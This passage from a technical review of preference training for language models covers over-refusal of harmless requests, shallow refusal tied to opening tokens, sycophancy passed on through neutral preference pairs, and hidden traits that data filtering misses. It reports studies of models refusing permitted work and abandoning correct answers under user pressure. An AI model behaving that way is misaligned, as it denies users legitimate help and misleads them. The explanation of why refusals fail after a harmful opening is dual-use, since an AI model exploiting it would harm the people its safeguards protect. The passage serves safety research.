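| Model | Untrained | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47 / 83 | 12 / 76 | 9 / 80 | 19 / 82 |
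| Gemma 2 27B | 58 / 84 | 8 / 81 | 10 / 81 | 19 / 85 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 / 94 | 22 / 89 | 27 / 89 | 58 / 95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66 / 95 | 10 / 81 | 15 / 91 | 48 / 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 / 94 | 6 / 74 | 6 / 76 | 38 / 88 |

DPO reduced harmful compliance more than BCT did on three of the five models and by about the same amount on Flash. It did worse than BCT on harmless requests for every model, but only the 10-point gap on Gemma 3 27B is large. The harmless test sets have 86 and 105 prompts, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. ACT mostly did not make the models refuse harmless requests, but the three newest models still answered many harmful ones.

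On one of the harmless test sets, the share of requests Flash answered fell from 98.1% to 63.8% with DPO and to 73.1% with BCT, drops too large to be chance. Part of this reflects which runs the researchers reported, since some milder BCT runs refused fewer harmless requests but were somewhat less safe. The researchers also left harmless requests out of the training data to keep the comparison simple, and they expect adding them would solve the problem.

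DPO had made Flash more sycophantic, but it worked well against harmful compliance. The filtering may explain the difference, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

Irpan and colleagues also tried training on only the rejected answers, using negative preference optimization (NPO) to make harmful answers less likely, but couldn't get it to work well despite much tuning. BCT, which uses only the good answers, achieved most of what DPO did.

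The extra caution comes from the pairs, not from DPO itself. When *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used DPO with ordinary human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, refusals of harmful requests fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points.

The source of the chosen refusals matters too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that refusals written by people were improbable under its model, and that training on them raised the model's refusal rate and damaged its other abilities. These side effects disappeared when the model wrote its own refusals, prompted by a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). But a model's own refusals aren't always better. When Irpan and colleagues trained Flash by SFT on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, it answered 87.5% of the harmless requests in one set, compared with 73.1%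 after BCT, though it also complied with harmful requests more often.

### Why "I cannot" is an easy lesson

A model can learn to refuse by changing little more than how its answers begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. The paper studied open models from 2023 and 2024 using 330 harmful instructions, and Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

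They also tested the base version of the model, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary text how a sentence with that opening tends to continue, so safety training can achieve a lot just by making the opening more likely.

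Qi and colleagues then compared the safety-trained and base models' next-token predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had made the model unlikely to start a harmful answer, but had done much less to keep it from continuing one it had already begun.

These models had gone through SFT and reinforcement learning, so the problem isn't specific to DPO. But a pair that sets "I cannot" against a compliant answer invites the same shortcut. The log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

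log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = Σ_t log( π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Suppose a model opens 90% of its answers to a harmful request with "Sure" and 10% with "I cannot", and training then makes "I cannot" almost certain and cuts "Sure" to 0.001%. With β = 0.1, this change in the opening words alone lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.226. If an answer does begin with "Sure", the harmful text that follows is just as likely as it was before training.

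The opening is also the easiest part to learn because nearly every pair trains the model to make "I cannot" more likely, while the harmful content varies by request.

### Learning to recover from a bad start

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, attribute part of DPO's weakness to its gradient weight, which shrinks as the gap in likelihood between the refusal and the harmful answer widens. If DPO widens this gap mostly by making the harmful answer less likely, training can nearly stop before the refusal is likely enough. Other answers, some of them harmful, may also become more likely.

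Their method, called DOOR, trains the refusal and penalises the harmful answer separately:

−log π_θ(y_s | x, y_h,<k) − (2/β) · log σ( −β log( π_θ(y_h | x) / π_ref(y_h | x) ) )

Here y_s is a safe refusal and y_h is a harmful answer. The first term trains the model to refuse after the request and the opening of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point k. It keeps raising the refusal's probability until the refusal is likely, however unlikely the harmful answer has become. The other term, NPO, has less effect as the harmful answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.5, the value in these experiments, its effect falls to about 1% of its initial strength once the harmful answer's log-probability has dropped by 10.

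The researchers trained a copy of the model to comply and used it to generate the harmful answers, so these are elicited negatives in a loose sense. A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens such as "cannot" that turn an answer into a refusal. It identifies them as the tokens to which a DPO-trained model assigns a higher probability than the original does.

The table gives the percentage of tests that produced a harmful answer. The SFT row uses only DOOR's refusal term, without the penalty. The middle column averages the results for two kinds of adversarially altered requests.

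| Training | Llama-3-8B, after a bad start | Llama-3-8B, altered requests | Gemma-2-2B, after a bad start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 25.3 | 34.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.6 | 6.0 |
| SFT | 7.1 | 14.0 | 1.0 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.1 | 0.5 |

When an answer had already begun badly, SFT achieved almost all of DOOR's improvement, so the harmful answers were most useful as openings from which the model learned to recover. Penalising them added little on that test but helped more on altered requests, lowering the rate of harmful answers from 14.0% to 9.4%. None of the methods helped Llama much in longer conversations that escalated gradually. DOOR cut harmful answers only from 52.1% to 48.9%, and W-DOOR cut them to 44.7%.

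The token probabilities support the diagnosis. DPO mainly changed the predictions for the first few tokens, whereas SFT with bad starts changed them more evenly along the answer. After a harmful opening, the refusals were less likely under DPO than in the original model. *Rethinking DPO* proposes a different remedy, Bounded-DPO, which keeps DPO's structure but limits how much the rejected answer can affect the loss.

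DOOR's effect on harmless requests is less clear. Zhao and colleagues used XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, along with harmful prompts that a model should refuse. They report that the original Gemma-2-2B refused 42.2% of XSTest, compared with 40.7% after DOOR and 44.0% after W-DOOR. These rates probably include the harmful prompts.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, retested W-DOOR on Gemma-2-2B using only 100 of XSTest's harmless prompts, and refusals rose from 2% to 9%. W-DOOR also gave less protection than the original results suggest, lowering harmful compliance only from 41.6% to 35.4% across ten kinds of adversarially worded request.

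Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's own method addresses a different kind of fragility. Refusals in open models can depend on a small share of neurons, so damage to those neurons can undo much of the safety training. The method gradually switches these neurons off during DPO training, starting with the most important, so that other parts of the network have to learn to refuse. It switches them back on at the end. Unlike RetMask, which disables parts of a model to produce bad answers, this method disables neurons to make training harder and takes its preference pairs from an existing safety dataset.

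The researchers tested the result by damaging the neurons that mattered most to refusals in the trained model and scoring its harmful answers from 0 to 1. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.71 without the training, 0.52 after plain DPO on the same data and 0.23 with the full method. Switching off random neurons during training gave 0.50, so the choice of neurons mattered. The full method also cut compliance with adversarially worded requests to 13.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 2% to 4%. However, the training data included 150 other harmless prompts from XSTest, which gave the method an advantage over W-DOOR on refusals of harmless prompts.

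### Harmless words that become cues to refuse

A request such as "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" has a harmful aim but also a lot of harmless wording. If training pairs it with a refusal, the model may learn to associate "create a video" or even "can you help me" with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such harmless cues refusal triggers.

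To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request while changing as little else as possible. They then trained a version of Llama 3 from which earlier developers had removed most refusals. It refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before training and all of them after SFT on harmful requests and refusals alone. Mixing in ordinary harmless examples lowered this to 71.4%. The rate fell further, to 45.4%, when the researchers reworded the cleaned-up requests until they had little in common with the originals. The model therefore seems to refuse many harmless requests because they resemble the harmful ones it was trained on.

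To fix this, they train the model on helpful answers to the cleaned-up requests. The table compares 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers.

| Harmless training data | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused (%) | School maths problems refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 85.7 | 16.8 | 0.0 |
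| Alpaca | 1.4 | 99.9 | 95.8 |
| Matched requests | 8.0 | 59.2 | 1.0 |

The matched examples did far better on harmless requests than a much larger general dataset, but somewhat worse on safety. The Alpaca run is an unusually weak baseline, though, because refusing nearly all school maths problems is a much more basic failure than confusing harmless requests with harmful ones. Even with the matched data, the model refused suspicious-looking requests more than three times as often as before training. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss refusals worded differently.

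How closely the examples match the harmful requests seems to matter. When loosely reworded examples replaced the matched ones, refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 21.1% to between 54% and 61%, while compliance with harmful requests fell slightly.

Matched requests could also remove the shortcut in preference training. If a model is trained on a harmful request with the refusal as the chosen answer, and a nearly identical harmless request with the refusal as the rejected answer, a general preference for "I cannot" helps with one pair and hurts with the other. The symmetric losses for images work the same way. Xue and colleagues used SFT and reinforcement learning, so they didn't test this.

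### Separating requests that look alike

Another approach changes how the model represents the requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that refusals of harmful and harmless-looking requests rose together during safety training. Throughout, a training step on a request from one group had a large effect on the model's answers to requests from the other.

They therefore added a stage before ordinary safety training by SFT. The new stage uses 250 harmless-looking prompts and 500 harmful ones, without any answers. A contrastive loss pulls together the internal representations of prompts in the same group and pushes the two groups apart.

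On OR-Bench, a large set of harmless requests that models often refuse, Qwen2.5-7B answered 34% after safety training alone and 71% with the extra stage. Adding the same harmless-looking prompts, with helpful answers, to the SFT data raised this to only 53%. The model's responses to harmful requests were safe 94–95% of the time in all three cases. Llama-3-8B improved from 59% to 85% on OR-Bench, while its share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 93% to 91%. Both models lost some answer quality, and GPT-4o-mini preferred their answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained models only about 46% of the time.

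Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, give a more detailed account of how refusals spread. For a harmless request, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. One training step on harmful requests changes m by approximately

η · ⟨ g_refuse − g_help, g_harmful ⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and each g is the gradient of the training loss for a particular prompt and answer. g_harmful comes from refusing harmful requests, g_refuse from refusing the harmless one, and g_help from answering it. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is larger when two gradients point in similar directions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, g_harmful was more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, so learning to refuse harmful requests also made refusals of harmless ones more likely.

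The GOAL method includes harmless requests in the training data but removes the part of their gradients that lies along the main directions of g_harmful. It also adds a contrastive loss. Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 20.0% of the hardest OR-Bench requests before this training and 73.0% after it, with no loss of safety. SFT on the same 500 examples reached 59.0%, so most of the gain for this older and unusually cautious model came from showing it 100 harmless-looking requests with helpful answers. Gemma-7B, however, fell from 62.3% to 58.1% with SFT but rose to 70.1% with GOAL.

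### Training against needless refusals

None of these remedies uses the model's own refusal of a harmless request as a rejected answer. SFT on a helpful answer makes the refusal less likely only indirectly. A preference pair with the helpful answer chosen and the refusal rejected would target the refusal directly. The DPO margin for that pair is β(m_ref − m_θ), so DPO would lower m, the quantity that Chen, Hao and colleagues found to rise during safety training.

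Few experiments have tested this approach on refusals. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) cites POROver, which applies preference optimization to over-refusal. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), the rejected answers include needless refusals and invented tool calls, but the setting is tool use rather than safety. The model should call a tool when the right one is available and decline when it isn't. No published comparison seems to isolate what elicited refusals, used as negative examples, add to SFT on the same helpful answers.

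If the chosen answer always complies and the rejected one always refuses, the model can lower its loss by becoming less willing to refuse anything. To prevent this, the training data would also need harmful requests where the chosen answer refuses, preferably ones that closely match the harmless requests.

Natural examples of needless refusals have become harder to find with the standard tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models refused only 0.4–2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. They still refused 15.2–45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set, so it would be a better source of pairs. Preference training on the model also can't change what a separate classifier blocks. On the hardest OR-Bench prompts, Anthropic's Opus 5 refused 6.2% itself, and a classifier blocked another 17.4%.

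## What else does a model learn from the difference between the two answers?

DPO rewards any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers, including differences that developers didn't intend. The form of its reward explains why.

### A reward for whatever separates two writers

Suppose one process, C, writes every chosen answer and another, R, writes every rejected one. These could be two models, or one model with and without a clear view of the picture. Take any two answers, a and b, to the same prompt. A pair has a as the chosen answer and b as the rejected one with probability p_C(a) · p_R(b), and the reverse with probability p_C(b) · p_R(a). Among all pairs of these two answers, the share in which a is the chosen one is therefore

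p_C(a) p_R(b) / [ p_C(a) p_R(b) + p_C(b) p_R(a) ] = σ( log[ p_C(a) / p_R(a) ] − log[ p_C(b) / p_R(b) ] )

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward of log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) ) for each answer y. DPO's reward is β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), so training fits the change in the model's probabilities to the log-ratio of the two writers' probabilities. An answer gets a high reward if C is much more likely than R to write it, regardless of its quality.

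Suppose C is accurate in 90% of its answers and R in 60%, while C hedges in 30% and R in 10%. If accuracy and hedging are independent, the reward is 1.79 higher for an accurate answer than an inaccurate one, and 1.35 higher for a hedged answer than an unhedged one. Developers who wanted only accuracy would therefore also be rewarding hedging, about three-quarters as much as accuracy.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, work backwards from a target, π*, to the rejected answers that would lead DPO to it. If the chosen answers come from the reference model, the rejected ones should follow

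π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( π_ref(y) / π*(y) )^β

Suppose a model calls polar bears brown in 30% of its answers and hedges in 20% of them, and developers want to cut "brown" to 10% without changing the hedging. With β = 1, the rejected answers should say "brown" 62% of the time and hedge 20% of the time. The ideal provocation therefore exaggerates the error by a particular amount and changes nothing else, which is close to what RLCD's developers advise.

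### Learning from two weak teachers

The same dependence on differences can be useful. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two answers, even if neither is better than what it already writes.

The first test used bold headings, which are easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading ones taught the model to add more headings rather than to aim for three. The average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading.

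Geng and colleagues' main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. The official preference data for this model contained answers from many models, some with about 70 billion parameters, scored by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues replaced this data with pairs of answers from two small models, always marking Qwen 2.5 3B's answer as better than Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official data. The two small models themselves scored only 57.5 and 45.8.

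These results seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and the quality of the rejected ones matters very little. The size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers may explain part of the disagreement. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, a larger gap helped only up to about 0.55 points on a five-point quality scale. Beyond that, worse rejected answers made little difference, as Pan and colleagues found. But Geng and colleagues also found little benefit from better chosen answers once the writer of those answers matched the model in training, and the size of the gap doesn't explain that.

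The experiment most similar to training on elicited negatives had a much smaller effect. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, its average score rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. Geng and colleagues suggest also making pairs with deliberately corrupted answers, but they didn't test this.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Training moves the student's weights along the difference between the two teachers' weights, so errors the teachers share cancel. Errors they don't share remain, but if those errors are random and the model has many dimensions, they rarely line up with the student's own. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student when the model has over 2,000 dimensions.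 Neither effect protects the student from a bad trait that tends to be stronger in the better teacher.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Sycophancy may be such a trait, because larger models often have more of it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public versions from each stage of training, to study how sycophancy spreads. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then objected to the model's answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The share of correct answers that the model abandoned rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

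Almost half of the 260,000 preference pairs followed the delta-learning recipe, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of about 35% (38.1% in the paper's detailed results). Swapping the chosen and rejected labels gave a rate of 0.6%.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio of the chosen teacher's sycophancy rate to the rejected teacher's explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Using this ratio adds an assumption to the log-ratio reward, because the reward's derivation concerns answers to the training prompts, while the sycophancy rates come from a separate test.

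The table shows some of these students.

| Chosen teacher (its rate, %) | Rejected teacher (its rate, %) | Student's rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | None | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | Qwen3-32B (13.6) | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4) | 11.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1) | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3) | Qwen3-4B (6.7) | 24.5 |
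| Qwen3-4B (6.7) | Qwen3-14B (5.3) | 6.6 |

Larger teachers are usually both more capable and more sycophantic, so the correlation could partly reflect ability. The last four rows help separate the two because the larger teacher there was less sycophantic. With the OLMo 2 teachers, the student became more sycophantic when the more sycophantic teacher wrote the chosen answers. But with the Qwen3 teachers, it became far more sycophantic when the larger, slightly less sycophantic teacher wrote them, so something besides the teachers' measured sycophancy must also matter.

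After SFT on the chosen answers from the full dataset, the student gave in to only 21.3% of objections, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other preference losses raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. As with the bold headings, the student trained with DPO went well beyond its teacher, giving in to almost three times as many objections as Qwen3-32B, which gave in to 13.6%.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and colleagues found a much weaker effect at the same stage of the same model, with DPO adding only 2.2 to 4.0 points on three other tests of sycophancy. One likely reason is that the model already scored 60–84% on those tests after SFT. Similarly, when Blank and colleagues' objections named a specific wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it.

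### Why filtering hardly helps

None of this came from examples of a model giving in. Only about 4% of the pairs contained a multi-turn conversation. In 11 pairs the user corrected a fact, and both answers accepted the correction. A judge model also found about as much agreement with users in the rejected answers as in the chosen ones. When only one answer endorsed a user's false claim, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for true claims.

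*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a related pattern in human preference data. On average, people chose slightly more validating answers, but the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. An audit that counts agreement without checking whether the user is right would give misleading results for both datasets.

Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that best matched the model's change in behaviour, but sycophancy didn't fall. Training on a random 10,000 delta-learning pairs raised the sycophancy rate only to 14.3%, but training on 75,000 brought it to about the level of the full DPO stage. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

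Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an explanation. They approximate the log-probability of a response r to a prompt p, given a system prompt s, as a dot product:

log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ ψ(p, r), φ(s) ⟩

Here ψ and φ turn texts into vectors. If the system prompt s describes a trait, adding it makes almost every response slightly more or less likely, even on unrelated subjects. Suppose 51% of 100,000 pairs push a trait up by one unit and 49% push it down by one. A reader who checked a few hundred pairs would notice nothing, but the net push is 2,000 units, over six times what chance would typically produce. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected pairs with small pushes in the same direction and trained a model to answer in Spanish on data that contained no Spanish. Their theory concerns system prompts, so applying it to differences between two teachers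 goes beyond what it covers.

Filtering does work when the pairs show the behaviour openly. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, which learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. In the most suspect pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs cut harmful answers by 63%, and swapping the labels on those pairs cut them by 78%. Leaving out data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote it cut harmful answers by 84%, so which models wrote the data mattered here too.

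When filtering fails, that alone doesn't prove that a signal is spread through the data. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed suspect examples from OLMo 3's SFT data. For most traits, this worked no better than removing random examples, with refusal the main exception. They suspect that the model had already learned an assistant's manner in earlier training and that almost any assistant-like data brings it out. But that explanation can't fully account for the DPO results, because reversing the labels on the same answers had the opposite effect.

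### What a provocation changes besides the error

No published experiment seems to have looked for this kind of transfer from elicited negatives, so the risks below are inferences.

A model that receives a noisy photograph may write a shorter, vaguer or more hesitant caption. DPO would then reward long, detailed and confident captions, which leave more room for hallucination. If developers hide the image completely, the model may reply that it can't see one. Using that reply as the rejected answer would train the model not to admit that evidence is missing. Disabling too many attention heads makes answers less coherent, so DPO may partly reward fluency the intact model already has.

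A chosen answer written by a stronger model reflects that model's habits as well as its ability. BPO paired captions by GPT-4V with answers from LLaVA, and the gap in ability between those two models resembles the one between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. If GPT-4V gives in to users more readily than LLaVA did, LLaVA may have learned to do the same, and the vision benchmarks that Pi and colleagues used wouldn't show it.

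Smaller datasets may carry less risk. Park and colleagues used 6,000 pairs, fewer than the 10,000 that barely affected OLMo 3, while BPO used about 168,000. But the threshold may differ for other models and training settings.

### Controls

Having one model write both answers, as RetMask does, removes differences in authorship, but the answers can still differ because of side effects of the provocation. A sham provocation can help measure these side effects. For example, RetMask compares its method with disabling other attention heads, which damages the model without targeting the skill in question.

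Developers can match length by discarding pairs until the chosen and rejected answers have the same average length and a similar spread. They can do the same for hedging, lists or any other feature they think to count. Geng and colleagues found that matching removes the effect for headings. When both answers had three headings, the model's average number of headings barely changed, from 5.9 to 6.1.

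Swapping the labels tests whether a change comes from the contrast between the answers. If the prompts or the extra training caused the change, the original and swapped labels should move the model in the same direction. In the headings experiment, the original labels raised the average to 81.1, while the swapped labels lowered it to 1.1. However, a swap reverses every difference at once, so if the chosen answers are both longer and more accurate, it can't show which difference mattered. The test is therefore most informative on pairs that developers have matched for length and style.

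Traits are hard to control if nobody thought to measure them. To find such traits before training, Bhalla and colleagues use a model's internal features to suggest which concepts separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones. People can then decide which concepts to allow. Goodfire's researchers grouped changes in a model's answers by their similarity to training pairs. Without looking for a particular behaviour, they found a group in which the model had started to comply with harmful requests.

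*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes SALVE, a method for putting a dataset's hidden effect into words. SALVE freezes the model and trains a set of vectors in place of its system prompt until the model fits the data well. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. In 18 of 20 attempts on number sequences written by a model with a favourite animal, the recovered prompt named the animal. SALVE also worked on preference pairs selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method. But each of those datasets was built using a single prompt, while the two answers in an elicited pair may differ in many ways at once.

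These audits don't replace ordinary tests before and after training. Researchers testing a method meant to reduce hallucinations should also report changes in sycophancy, refusals and answer length.

### Using the difference on purpose

The result with reversed labels is more hopeful, because it suggests that developers could use pairs on neutral subjects to nearly eliminate sycophancy if they chose their teachers for that purpose.

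The reversed pairs themselves aren't a good way to do it. The 0.6% rate applies only to objections that don't suggest another answer. When the user named a wrong answer, the model still gave in 81.7% of the time, down from 97.5% after SFT. Its accuracy on the full multiple-choice exam also fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. This was partly because the model had become wordy, and 21% of its replies contained no readable choice within the length limit. But the training also taught it to prefer the answers of a much weaker model.

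A chosen teacher that is both more capable and less sycophantic than the rejected one should avoid this trade-off. OLMo-2-32B is both compared with OLMo-2-7B, and training on this pair raised the student's accuracy slightly, to 57.6%. The student's sycophancy rate was 11.9%, almost the same as before training rather than triple.

Elicitation could produce more closely matched answers, because one model would write both, with a system prompt making it more sycophantic for the rejected ones. The wording of the prompt would matter. When Blank and colleagues told OLMo 3 that it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with users, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers rose by only 0.8 percentage points. When they told it that it yielded to social pressure and changed disputed answers, the rate rose from 22.6% to 38.6%. They used the second prompt only to select existing pairs. Students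 trained on the selected delta-learning pairs were less than 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on random ones, though the same method had a clearer effect on another preference dataset, Tulu 2.5. Nobody seems to have used such a prompt to write rejected answers to neutral questions, which would test whether a difference created by a prompt spreads the way a difference between teachers does.
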